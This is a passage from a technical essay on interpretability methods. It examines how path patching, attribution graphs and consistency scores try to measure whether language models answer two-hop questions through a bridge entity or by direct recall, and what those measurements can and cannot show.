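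Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also recommend using the same replacement input for every path they change, partly because paths can cancel each other out. If one component writes some information and another erases it, changing either path alone has a large effect, but changing both together has almost none. Testing the paths one at a time would make both look important.

Their main measure, the proportion explained, is not the share that a route contributes. They keep the paths they consider important at their original values, replace all the others, and calculate:

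proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output ÷ average change when every path is replaced)

This measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient. The paper compares it to a majority vote among identical voters, in which any majority explains 100% of the result. If either route alone could keep Austin ahead by the full margin, each would score 100%.

One of their experiments shows how much the sum of separate path effects can differ from the combined effect. A two-layer model had learned to continue phrases that appeared earlier in the text, using attention heads that each take three kinds of input. For each kind, the researchers replaced the paths they thought didn't matter. The resulting changes were 36%, 51% and 47% of the baseline, which add up to 134%, but replacing all three groups at once produced a change of only 72%. Part of the gap comes from using absolute changes, since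 a rise and a fall both count as positive when measured separately but can cancel when combined.

### The recanting witness

Path patching has a deeper problem when both routes pass through the same intermediate variable. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains it with an example in which the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

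To answer this, pneumonia has to take two values at once. Its value without AZT must determine whether antibiotics are prescribed, while its value with AZT must determine its direct effect on survival. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because its "story" changes from one path to the other. Formally, a recanting witness is a variable, other than the original cause, that has an active path from the cause and both an active path and a blocked path to the outcome.

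They prove that even perfect experiments can't determine the effect in general when a recanting witness exists. Suppose one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. The drug might make one third of patients ill and leave the others unchanged. Or it might change the outcome for everyone, making two thirds ill and protecting the remaining third. Every trial would give the same results in both cases, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug.

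This problem doesn't arise in a language model, because a computer can send the Dallas version of a vector to one component and the Oakland version to another. But a recanting witness is still a source of interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noted that the residual stream creates a recanting witness around every component, because the vector entering a layer feeds both the component and the connection that bypasses it.

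By the middle layers, a single vector at the "Dallas" position holds both Dallas and Texas, and the attention heads that read it may use either or both. Giving one head a separate copy of the vector doesn't show which one the head uses, because the copy still contains both the subject and the bridge.

A fork at the subject itself would not be a problem, because the definition excludes the original cause. If one route started from the word "Dallas" and the other from a separately computed "Texas", path patching could substitute Oakland for Dallas on either route. But models often process a name before using it. For example, early layers may have to combine "Michigan" and "City" into a single entity, and that representation could then feed both the bridge and the direct route.

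### Splitting the vector

To address this, researchers can divide the vector into smaller parts and give each part its own paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe splitting a vector into the part that lies in a chosen subspace and the remainder, as Huang and Wang later did for flags. If the subspace contains exactly the information about the state, the researcher can send California through that part and leave Dallas in the remainder. Groups of features can serve the same purpose.

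However, any subspace gives such a split, so the split is not evidence that the researcher has chosen the right one. Suppose the bridge's true effect is 10 and the direct route's is 4, with no interaction. If the subspace holds 80% of the bridge's effect and a quarter of the direct route's, patching it lowers the margin by 8 + 1 = 9. This estimate is close to 10 only because the two errors partly cancel.

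Even if a finer unit perfectly separates the Dallas and Texas parts of a vector, the two can still interact in later layers. An attention head or MLP layer may respond to their combination, and normalization rescales both parts together.

### What an edge weight measures

Avin and colleagues mention an exception to their result. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the weights along that path, so it can be determined even when there is a recanting witness. Attribution graphs use this property by making a model linear for one prompt at a time.

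*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds these graphs using a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to substitute for the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For a particular prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalization scaling factors, and adds error nodes that supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's.

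With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum over the features, tokens and error nodes that feed it:

input to target = sum of (activation of source × fixed weight from source to target)

Each term is the weight of one edge in the graph. The *circuit-tracer* package calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output logits.

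Suppose the edges leading into the Austin–Sacramento margin have these weights:

| Source | Edge weight |
|---|---|
| Texas features | 5 |
| Dallas features | 1.5 |
| "Capital" features | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | 1 |
| Total margin | 8 |

Suppose also that Dallas supplies four fifths of the input to the Texas features, and that their output is proportional to their input. The path from Dallas through Texas then contributes 4, and the direct path contributes 1.5. The share that passes through Texas depends on what is measured. The Texas features supply 62.5% of the whole margin, but the path from Dallas through Texas supplies only 50%. That path carries 73% of the 5.5 that starts at Dallas.

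The edge weights divide up a margin of 8 on a single prompt, while the earlier shares divided up a total effect of 16, the change between the Dallas and Oakland prompts. A feature that favors Austin equally on both prompts therefore gets a weight in the graph but cancels out of the total effect.

Freezing attention leaves out the computation that determines which positions a head reads and how strongly. If the word "state" helps the final position attend to information about Texas, the graph includes the information that moves but not why the head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of features. But an attention score depends on the product of what two positions supply, not a simple sum, so there is again no unique way to divide the credit between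 them.

In the example, error nodes contribute 1 of the 8, and the graph doesn't show whether that amount belongs to the compositional or the direct route. Error nodes also make the graph look more faithful than the transcoder is by itself, because the edges add up to the original model's margin only when these nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder-based replacement matched the original model's top token on only 50% of prompts.

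The sum is therefore a share of a replacement model's output, after that model has been adjusted to match one run. If Oakland replaced Dallas in the prompt, the attention patterns, normalization, errors and active features could change, and the old weights might not predict the new margin. A cross-layer feature might also do in one step what the original model does in two. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" in Haiku's graph is good evidence of a shortcut in the replacement model, but weaker evidence that the original model skipped Texas.

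Percentages calculated after pruning need even more care. A common procedure ignores the signs of the edge weights and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. This is useful for finding influential nodes, but it would count a direct route that made Austin less likely as a positive contribution.

### A formula with two routes

Liu and colleagues wrote an equation in which a compositional share would have a clear meaning. For the Dallas question, it becomes:

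P(Austin) ≈ w_hop × P(Texas | Dallas, state) × P(Austin | Texas, capital) + w_direct × P(Austin | direct recall) + other paths

Here w_hop and w_direct are the probabilities that the model takes the compositional (hop-by-hop) path and the direct path on this prompt. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.4, each hop succeeds with probability 0.9, and direct recall succeeds with probability 0.7. The compositional path then contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486, and the direct path contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If there are no other paths, the compositional share is 0.486 / (0.486 + 0.28), or about 63%.

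The equation is easy to interpret, but it may not describe how a transformer works. It treats the paths as alternatives, one of which the model takes with some probability, but a transformer can follow both in the same run and add their effects to the logits. The equation also has no negative terms, so it can't represent a direct path that makes the correct answer less likely.

Liu and colleagues used the equation to motivate an experiment with random noise. They ran the model on the original question, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's representation at the input. They then copied a single activation from the noisy run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They changed one activation rather than the whole run because noise at the input could also change which path the model takes.

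In GPT-J, noisy activations at the last few tokens in early layers lowered the answer's probability more than those at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In LLaMA 3 8B, noise at the last tokens had much less effect than noise at the subject. Liu and colleagues interpret the early signal at the last tokens as something like intuition, which can influence the choice of answer without taking part in the earlier hops.

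The experiment does not estimate w_hop or w_direct. A noisy vector at the subject can damage both routes, and a noisy vector at the last token can damage direct recall as well as any information about the bridge that has already arrived there. Each measurement gives a drop in the total probability without showing which term caused it. Estimating the weights would have required at least an intervention that affected only one route.

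Their decoding results don't give the weights either. On four-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B, the answer appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first bridge, but this gap fell to about 0.2 layers under one of the strict filters for removing noisy decoder outputs. In GPT-J, the first bridge appeared before the answer, at layer 5.4 compared with layer 9.5.

On two-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became decodable at layer 4.6 on average, compared with layer 10.1 for the answer. But among 258 two-hop questions for which both entities were decodable, the answer came first in 37.2%, compared with 69.8% of 116 four-hop questions. The 37.2% doesn't measure the direct route's share, since an entity can be decodable early without contributing much to the answer.

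### Separate scores for the bridge and the answer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, gave each component of GPT-2 Large one score for the bridge and one for the final answer. The bridge score used the first-hop question. In the Dallas example, that question would ask which state contains the city, and the margin would be Texas over California. The answer score used the full two-hop question, for which the margin would be Austin over Sacramento.

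They calculated both scores by denoising one component at a time, at every token position, and dividing the recovered margin by the total effect for that question.

Across 100 questions, 54 of the model's 720 attention heads averaged at least 1% on one or both measures. The researchers called a head "bridge-dominant" if its bridge score was more than twice its answer score, and "final-dominant" if its answer score was more than twice its bridge score. There were 14 bridge-dominant heads, 9 final-dominant heads and 31 that contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge-dominant heads and 31 for the final-dominant ones, a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

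The order fits a model that finds the bridge before the answer, but the scores can't be turned into shares for the two routes. They come from different prompts and have different denominators, so a head that scores 4% for the bridge and 1% for the answer isn't 80% compositional. On the first-hop question, Texas is the answer the model has to produce, so a head with a high bridge score may be helping to output state names, and it might do nothing with Texas when the question asks for the capital. The answer score also combines everything that passes through a head, regardless of route.

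Zhao and colleagues used circuits like these to edit facts. They ranked the connections between components by an approximation to patching, then updated only the weights involved in the highest-ranked ones. In a test on 1,000 cases, the edited model answered 67.7% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 26.0% when they updated all the MLP layers and 15.1% when they updated random connections. This is good evidence that the selected connections help the model use an edited fact in a longer chain. It doesn't show how much each route contributed before the edit, because training can strengthen one route or create another.

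Path patching could test whether the two groups of heads are linked, which the two scores don't establish. A researcher could take the outputs of the 14 bridge-dominant heads from the Oakland run and send them only to the later final-dominant heads in the Dallas run. If the margin fell, the final-dominant heads would be using something that the bridge-dominant heads supplied. The researcher would still have to check that this was information about California and not other information about Oakland.

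## Consistency scores: does stronger recall of the bridge bring the two answers together?

If a model finds an answer through the bridge, strengthening its recall of the bridge should move its answer toward the one it gives when the prompt names the bridge. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (They are a different group from the one that proposed the Attribute Rate Ratio.) One of their two-hop prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. The matching one-hop prompt is "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named".

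### Two scores and a nudge

The entity recall score measures how strongly the model represents the bridge at the last token of the phrase describing it, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". It applies the logit lens to the vector there and takes the log probability of the first token of the bridge's name:

recall at layer l = log softmax(normalized vector after layer l × output matrix), read at the token "Stevie"

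The consistency score compares the model's complete next-token distributions for the two prompts. If p is the output for the one-hop prompt and q is the output for the two-hop prompt, then:

consistency = −½ × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) − ½ × (−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ)

Each expression in parentheses is a cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the other. The score is therefore zero or negative, and a higher score is supposed to indicate more similar outputs.

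Yang and colleagues compared whole distributions because the model's one-hop answer may be wrong. A model that has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother could still use that name to answer the two-hop question, and a test based on the probability of "Lula" would miss it. This is an advantage over most of the methods described so far, which need a known correct answer.

The test for the first hop compares recall of Stevie Wonder in the original prompt with recall in a prompt that describes someone else. The researchers changed either the subject, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted a success if recall was higher with the original prompt.

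The test for the second hop has five steps.

1. Run the two-hop prompt and take the vector x after layer l at the last token of the description.
2. Calculate the gradient of the recall score with respect to x, which is the direction that raises recall fastest.
3. Replace x with x + α × gradient, where α sets the size of the nudge, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Calculate how fast the consistency score changes with α at α = 0.
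5. Count a success if this rate of change is positive.

### Results in LLaMA 2

Yang and colleagues ran both tests at every layer of three LLaMA 2 models, using 45,595 pairs of prompts covering 52 types of fact composition, such as "mother of song's singer". The table gives the highest success frequency at any layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, subject changed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
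| First hop, relation changed | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The first hop became more frequent as model size increased, but the second did not. With this many prompts, even 0.61 is much too far above 0.5 to be sampling noise.

In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the subject changed and up to 38% when the relation changed, compared with a chance level of 25%. But if the two tests were unrelated, we would expect both to succeed on about 45% of prompts, the product of their separate peak rates (0.71 × 0.64). This comparison is rough because the peaks fall in different layers, but it suggests that passing one test does little to predict whether a prompt passes the other. We would expect a closer link if the tests were detecting two halves of one pathway.

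The averages hide large differences between types of question. When the subject changed, 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts in the 70B model. Yang and colleagues chose 64% because two independent tests that each succeed 80% of the time would both succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In their introduction, they say these types show the pathway in more than 80% of cases, which overstates a 64% rate of passing both tests. The types also range in size from 31 to 3,761 prompts, so 23% of the types may not be close to 23% of the prompts.

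### Why 0.64 is not 64% of the output

The second-hop result means that at layer 30 of the 7B model, the consistency score had a positive slope for 64% of prompts. Nothing in this figure depends on how steep the slope was. By the chain rule, the slope in step 4 is the dot product of two gradients:

slope = (gradient of consistency) · (gradient of recall)

It is positive whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. The vectors in LLaMA 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular, with a dot product equally likely to be positive or negative. A prompt whose gradients are just under 90 degrees apart counts as much as one whose gradients point the same way.

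In an invented example, 64 of 100 prompts have a slope of 0.01 and the other 36 have a slope of −0.5. The frequency of positive slopes is 0.64, but the average slope is about −0.17, so a small increase in recall would make the outputs less consistent on average. If the 64 slopes were 0.5 and the others −0.01, the frequency would still be 0.64 and the average would be about +0.32.

Even as a count of prompts, 0.64 includes many successes that could be due to chance. Suppose every prompt with a real second hop has a positive slope and every other prompt has an even chance of one. Then 28% of prompts would have a real second hop, because 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.64. Other mixtures would also give 0.64. For example, some real connections could lower consistency and cancel some that raise it.

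The nudge is also infinitesimal, so the slope at α = 0 describes how the output would respond to slightly more recall than the model already has. This can be very different from the bridge's contribution, which is the difference in output between normal recall and none. Suppose the margin for "Lula" is 0 when the model has no recall of Stevie Wonder, 7 at half its normal recall, and 8 at normal recall or above. The whole margin depends on the bridge, yet the slope at normal recall is close to zero and could have either sign. A purely compositional model could therefore score near 0.5 on this test.

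The test changes one layer at a time, at one position. A late nudge, like a late patch, can't change information that has already moved to the final position. This probably matters at layer 30, because the 7B model has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and only the attention in layer 31 can still carry the nudge to the final position. Shi looked for the point at which LLaMA 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, stops using information from the bridge's position. Blocking all attention to the end of the description from layer 18 onward left 95% of the model's correct answers intact, while blocking it from early layers removed 40% to 48% of correct answers across three models. If LLaMA 2 behaves similarly, the highest frequency of positive slopes comes from a layer where the bridge's position has very little left to contribute.

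The first-hop peak of 0.71 is even later, at layer 31, where the vector at the description can no longer affect the final position. At that layer, the recall score is just the log probability that the model would write "Stevie" as the next word after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'".

Yang and colleagues did not present these frequencies as shares of the output. They expected models to combine several routes and set out to detect one of them, not necessarily the most important for the answer. They also suggested that the effects might be a lower bound on a model's two-hop reasoning ability, because they tracked changes through a single layer while the real pathway is probably spread over several. This is reasonable for prompts where the connection lies outside the place they tested. But 0.64 is not a lower bound on the fraction of prompts that use the second hop, since some positive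 slopes occur by chance, and it doesn't bound how much of any answer passes through the bridge.

The flat second-hop results are also weaker evidence about scaling than they may seem, because positive slopes could become steeper in a larger model without changing how often the slope is positive. Yang and colleagues thought the results might reflect a fundamental limitation of current architectures or training, and linked them to an earlier finding that larger models close little of the gap between knowing two facts and combining them. In later models, however, two-step answers have improved with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed a two-step question after answering both steps correctly. The failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, although it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

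### Agreement without the bridge

Both prompts have the same correct answer, so the model's outputs can agree even if it never uses the bridge. A model that had memorized a direct link from "Superstition" to Lula, and had separately memorized the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, would give similar outputs to both. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that the model reaches the two-hop answer through the bridge.

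Some of the dataset's questions would be very easy to answer by a direct route. One prompt asks for the country where the president of Somalia was born, and the answer is Somalia. Another asks who founded the organization led by CEO Vasily Levanov, and the answer is Vasily Levanov. A model could get both right by copying a name from the prompt. The dataset was not screened for such shortcuts, though later question sets remove many of them.

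The nudge improves on the raw score because it measures a change in consistency, so a direct link that ignores the nudged vector would add nothing to the slope. But consistency could also rise for reasons other than a second hop. The two prompts differ only in the description, and both call for a person's name. A nudge toward "Stevie" may therefore bring the outputs together by making any personal name more likely, without the model using anything it knows about Stevie Wonder's family. The recall score also uses only the first token of the name, and "Stevie" could equally be the start of "Stevie Nicks".

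Yang and colleagues confirmed the chance level with a randomly initialized model, in which the slope was positive about half of the time. That is the right baseline for a network that has learned nothing, but in a trained network, a nudge toward an irrelevant singer might also succeed more than half of the time. The important comparison is therefore between nudges toward that singer and nudges toward Stevie Wonder.

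The researchers also tested the consistency score with prompts that supplied part of the reasoning. The plain two-hop prompt had the lowest average consistency with the one-hop prompt. Consistency was higher when the prompt also gave Lula as the answer, and highest when it stated only that the singer was Stevie Wonder and left the model to recall the mother's name. They took this as indirect evidence that the score tracks how much the model uses what it knows about the bridge. The result shows that the score rises when the prompt names the bridge, which the model then has little reason to ignore. The test didn't compare a model using the bridge with one using a direct link, so it can't show that the score distinguishes the two.

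### How the score can rise as the outputs move apart

The consistency score can be higher when the two outputs differ than when they are identical, which is a flaw in a measure of agreement. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the one-hop output is fixed at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the two-hop output is the same, both cross-entropies are 0.802 and the score is −0.802. If the two-hop output is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the cross-entropies are 0.847 and 0.677, which average 0.762, so the score rises to −0.762.

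The reason is that the score combines two quantities:

consistency = −(average entropy of the two outputs) − (average divergence between them)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over both directions. It is zero only when the outputs are identical. The table shows both quantities for three possible two-hop outputs, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

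| Two-hop output | Average entropy | Average divergence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 | 0 | −0.802 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.720 | 0.041 | −0.762 |
| (0.867, 0.097, 0.036) | 0.636 | 0.087 | −0.724 |

The last row shows the highest score any two-hop output can reach against this one-hop output. From the first row to the last, the two outputs diverge steadily, but the two-hop output also becomes more confident. Its entropy falls by more than the divergence grows, so the score rises.

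This affects the sign test. When the two outputs are identical, the divergence is at its minimum, so an infinitesimal nudge leaves it unchanged. The sign of the score's slope then depends only on whether the nudge moves probability toward the tokens that the one-hop prompt favors. A nudge that only raised the probability of the model's top token would therefore count as evidence of a second hop.

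Yang and colleagues chose cross-entropy because, in their view, a divergence contains an entropy term that is irrelevant to consistency and could dominate the score. It is true that the formula for KL divergence includes an entropy:

KL divergence from p to q = (cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) − (entropy of p)

But the subtraction removes the part of the cross-entropy that comes from p being spread out, which is why the divergence is zero when the outputs match. Keeping that part makes no difference for half of the score, because the nudge doesn't affect the one-hop output and its entropy stays constant. The other half includes the entropy of the two-hop output, which the nudge can change. The argument therefore supports using a divergence instead.

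Confidence and agreement are different results and should have separate numbers. Letting confidence count still has some merit. If stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model more confident in "Lula", that could well be an effect of the second hop, but a divergence would penalize it once the two-hop output became more confident than the one-hop output. How often the choice of measure changed the sign for real prompts is an open question, which a second calculation on the same outputs would answer.

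### Later uses and tests

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, used both scores to study quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They compared compressed and full-precision versions of LLaMA 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models on the same dataset. The effects varied between layers, models and compression methods. In LLaMA 3 8B, compression lowered both scores in the early layers and raised them in the later ones.

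They plotted the difference in consistency score at every layer, but the score compares two final outputs, so it has no value at individual layers. The plots may instead show the slopes from the nudge test or how often those slopes were positive. Both vary by layer, but the method description mentions only the similarity of the outputs. Without knowing which quantity the plots show, we can't tell whether compression made the second hop stronger or only changed how often a slope was positive.

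The accuracy figures for LLaMA 3 8B also call for caution. The full-precision model answered 4.5% of two-hop questions correctly and an 8-bit version answered 20.9%, even though the full-precision model did better on a separate test of single facts (77.6% against 71.4%). It seems more likely that the two versions responded differently to the prompts than that compression improved reasoning fourfold.

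Shi tests more directly whether stronger recall helps the second hop, by fine-tuning models on a new first fact, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asking two-hop questions that depend on it. One version of the training added a term that raised the logit-lens probability of the new bridge at the end of its description, which is close to raising the entity recall score. Another made the vector at that position resemble the one the model produces when given the bridge's name. The table shows accuracy on 213 two-hop questions.

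| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Plus higher logit-lens recall | 29% | 26% | 30% |
| Plus the model's own reading of the bridge | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Raising recall did not help here. It helped a little on a second set of 1,380 questions about fictional people, where accuracy rose from 11% to 20% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 22% in LLaMA 3 8B. Matching the model's own reading raised accuracy to 41% and 49%, respectively.

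This training result suggests that a vector can become more likely to produce the word "Japan" without becoming a more useful representation of Japan, although training changes the model's weights while a nudge changes one vector. A separate measurement supports this. Among 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, the logit lens placed the entity in the top ten for 78% when applied at the position where the model states the fact. At the end of a description of the same entity, it did so for at most 0.1% across layers 8 to 26. A gradient that raises the logit-lens score may therefore point in a direction that the second hop hardly uses, and the nudge test would then miss a bridge that contributes a great deal.

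### What a version that reports size would need

A finite version of the test would replace the infinitesimal nudge with a change of known size, most naturally by giving the description's position the state it would have if the prompt had named the bridge. Shi did something close to this after the fine-tuning, replacing the vector at the end of the description with the original model's representation of the new bridge. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the same 213 questions, in fill-in-the-blank form, from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Inserting the old bridge or an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20% accuracy in any of the three models. This control, which the sign test lacks, shows that the improvement required the right entity.

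The output measure should be a divergence or a margin, taken before and after the change. If the divergence between the two outputs fell from 0.60 to 0.45, stronger recall would have closed a quarter of the gap. That fraction is the benefit of adding recall, not the share of the original answer that came through the bridge. In the earlier example where the margin had already leveled off at 8, adding recall would close none of the gap even though the bridge supplied the entire margin.

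Measuring how much the bridge already contributes requires lowering recall as well as raising it, and reporting the response at several strengths. Swapping in the singer of "Thriller" avoids the need to choose a neutral state, as an ablation requires, and also deals with the shared answer. A researcher would put the representation of Michael Jackson into the "Superstition" prompt and measure how far the output moves toward the output for "The mother of Michael Jackson is named", where the answer is Katherine. A direct link from "Superstition" to Lula would now reduce that movement.

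The replacement should also leave the output unchanged when the entity stays the same. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this in a small transformer trained on made-up facts, replacing the bridge's representation in a two-hop question with the same entity's representation from a different fact. Early in training, this often made the answer wrong, but it succeeded more often as the model learned to represent each entity consistently. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. For the Stevie Wonder prompt, the replacement could come from "the singer of 'Sir Duke'", another Stevie Wonder song, and would serve the same purpose as the Houston donor in the Dallas example.

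If the margins are measured on the "Superstition" and "Thriller" prompts and on both mixtures, the finite test becomes the four-run comparison, and the researcher no longer needs the consistency score to calculate a share. The score could still help with questions where the model's own one-hop answer is wrong. The researcher would use the model's answers to the two one-hop prompts, right or wrong, as the two sides of the margin.

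## Checking the methods where the route is known

Nobody knows the true share for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. Researchers can instead test a method on questions where they know which route the model takes. A method that apportions credit should attribute nearly all of the total effect to the bridge on composition-only questions, where the direct route is unavailable, and almost none on memory-only questions, where the model has memorized the subject and the answer as a pair.

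A method has to be right on both kinds of question, because a bad method can be right on one. Swapping the whole vector at the subject in the first layer would credit the bridge with 100% of the answer on both kinds, and an edit too weak to change anything would credit it with 0% on both. The studies closest to this test use mainly composition-only questions, so they can detect a method that misses part of the bridge's effect, but not one that counts the direct route's effect as the bridge's.

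### Models trained on made-up facts

The surest way to know what a model could have memorized is to write its training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on 500 made-up people in five groups of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", each linked a person to a random person in the next group. They trained the models on every individual fact and some of the multi-hop questions, then tested them on questions left out of training.

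The interventions used a model that answered four-hop questions, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer?", with 100% accuracy. It was trained on 2 million of the 16 million possible questions. The links are random, so general knowledge doesn't help, and the model can't have memorized the answers to questions it wasn't trained on.

The researchers took 3,000 of the unseen questions and patched the residual stream at the last token with the one from another question, the donor. They chose each donor so that only one entity in the chain differed. For example, a donor with a different first bridge had the same second and third bridges and the same final answer. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

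The donor and recipient have the same answer, so copying it would keep its probability high. A fall has to come from something else in the donor's state, most plausibly the changed bridge. Changing the first bridge had the most effect in layer 1, while changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. Later entities mattered in deeper layers. Patches at earlier tokens had no effect.

However, the same choice of donor makes it impossible to calculate a share. Replacing the whole question with the donor's would leave the answer unchanged, so the total effect, which is the denominator of the share, is zero. The study therefore meets only part of the test. It shows that patching detects the bridge on composition-only questions, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer passes through the bridge, and it has no memory-only questions.

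Leaving a four-hop question out of training also doesn't guarantee that the model answers it one hop at a time. There are only 40,000 combinations of a starting person and two relations, so each appeared about 50 times in the training questions. The model could have learned to jump from some people straight to the second bridge. The effect of changing the first bridge shows that the model didn't always do this, but it may have done so sometimes.

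Questions that a model answers from memory alone might have been available with little extra work. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on only 20,000 three-hop questions, it answered 2.5% of unseen ones correctly. If such a model can still answer the questions it trained on, it must have memorized most of those answers, and changing the bridge entity should have little effect on them.

### Swapping one entity in a ten-hop chain

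Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, swapped a narrower part of the vector. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times, and theirs ran a block of four layers six times. The model had learned roughly 2,000 facts connecting 200 entities through 10 relations, and they tested it on ten-hop chains that were not in its training data.

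At the start of each loop, they used trained decoders to find the last entity the model had reached in the chain, then patched that entity. The main patch replaced only part of the vector, as in Huang and Wang's flag experiment. It replaced the 199 directions (out of 768) that the decoder uses to tell the 200 entities apart. The donor chain had a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ended with the donor's answer.

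| Loop | Entity directions | Whole vector | Random directions, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

As a control, the researchers used donors that had reached the same entity from a different start and through different relations. The Houston donor serves the same purpose for the Dallas question. The model kept its original answer in at least 99.5% of cases when they patched the entity directions, and in at least 98.3% when they patched the whole vector. Any other information the vector held about the earlier part of the chain therefore hardly affected the answer.

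A copied answer is harder to rule out here than in the four-hop study, because the researchers were looking for the donor's own answer. The timing is evidence against copying, since the change moved down the chain in order. After patches in loops 2 to 4, the decoders found the next two entities of the new chain one loop later in 81% to 98% of cases. After patches in the first four loops, the new answer appeared before loop 5 in at most 0.4% of cases.

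Because the route is known, the table also shows roughly how large a swap's error can be. The model had no memorized link from the start of these chains to the end, so a perfect swap should have redirected every answer. In loop 4, swapping even the whole vector redirected only 84%. A direct route from the starting entity can't explain the other 16%. The model may have already begun to use the old entity at another position, or skipped over it with a two-relation jump. Progress also varied more between chains at loop 4, where the entity the researchers patched was the last one reached in only 51% of them. In a pretrained model, it would be easy to mistake a shortfall of this size for evidence of a direct route.

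The loop 1 result shows that a patch can also score highly without testing a bridge. The model had not yet worked out any bridge, so the patch replaced the starting entity. It produced the donor's answer in 98.6% of cases, more than any bridge patch in the table achieved with the entity directions.

Massoli and colleagues come closer than Yao's group to meeting the composition-only half of the test, because they redirected the answer and included a same-entity control. But their measure is a flip rate, and their results come from one trained model. They also had no memory-only questions, so we don't know whether the same patch would show no effect when the model doesn't use the bridge.

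### When a late swap has no effect

A swap can also fail because the model has already used the bridge. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, show this in a three-layer model with a latent chain of thought, which means that it carries out intermediate steps in vectors instead of writing them in words. Between the question and the answer it produces six such vectors, or thoughts. The question consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the model has to calculate:

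bridge = x₁ × x₂ + 1

answer = bridge × x₃ + 1

Both results are remainders after division by 50. Liang and Pan chose pairs of questions with the same x₃ but different bridges and answers, and swapped the vector at one position at a time. In a separate experiment, they blocked the answer position from attending to the start marker, the six thoughts and the end marker, which reduced accuracy to 3.8% on questions the model normally answered correctly. They then restored access to one position at a time.

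| Position | Swap gives the donor's answer | Accuracy with access to this position only |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping only thought 5 would wrongly suggest that the answer hardly depends on the bridge. Thought 5 still holds enough information for the model to answer 47% of the questions without access to the other thoughts. In a normal run, though, the model can get the bridge from thoughts 1 to 4, which a swap at thought 5 leaves unchanged. The 0.5% therefore shows that the model no longer depends on the bridge at that position, but it isn't evidence of a direct route from the subject to the answer.

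The start marker shows the opposite pattern. The answer position gets almost nothing directly from the marker, but swapping the marker usually changes the answer because the model computes its later thoughts from it. Only early swaps change every later copy of the bridge.

Liang and Pan describe a "near-direct" route in this model that carries the number x₃ to the answer position. This route doesn't let the model skip the bridge, because x₃ determines what the model does with the bridge, much as the word "capital" does in the Dallas question.

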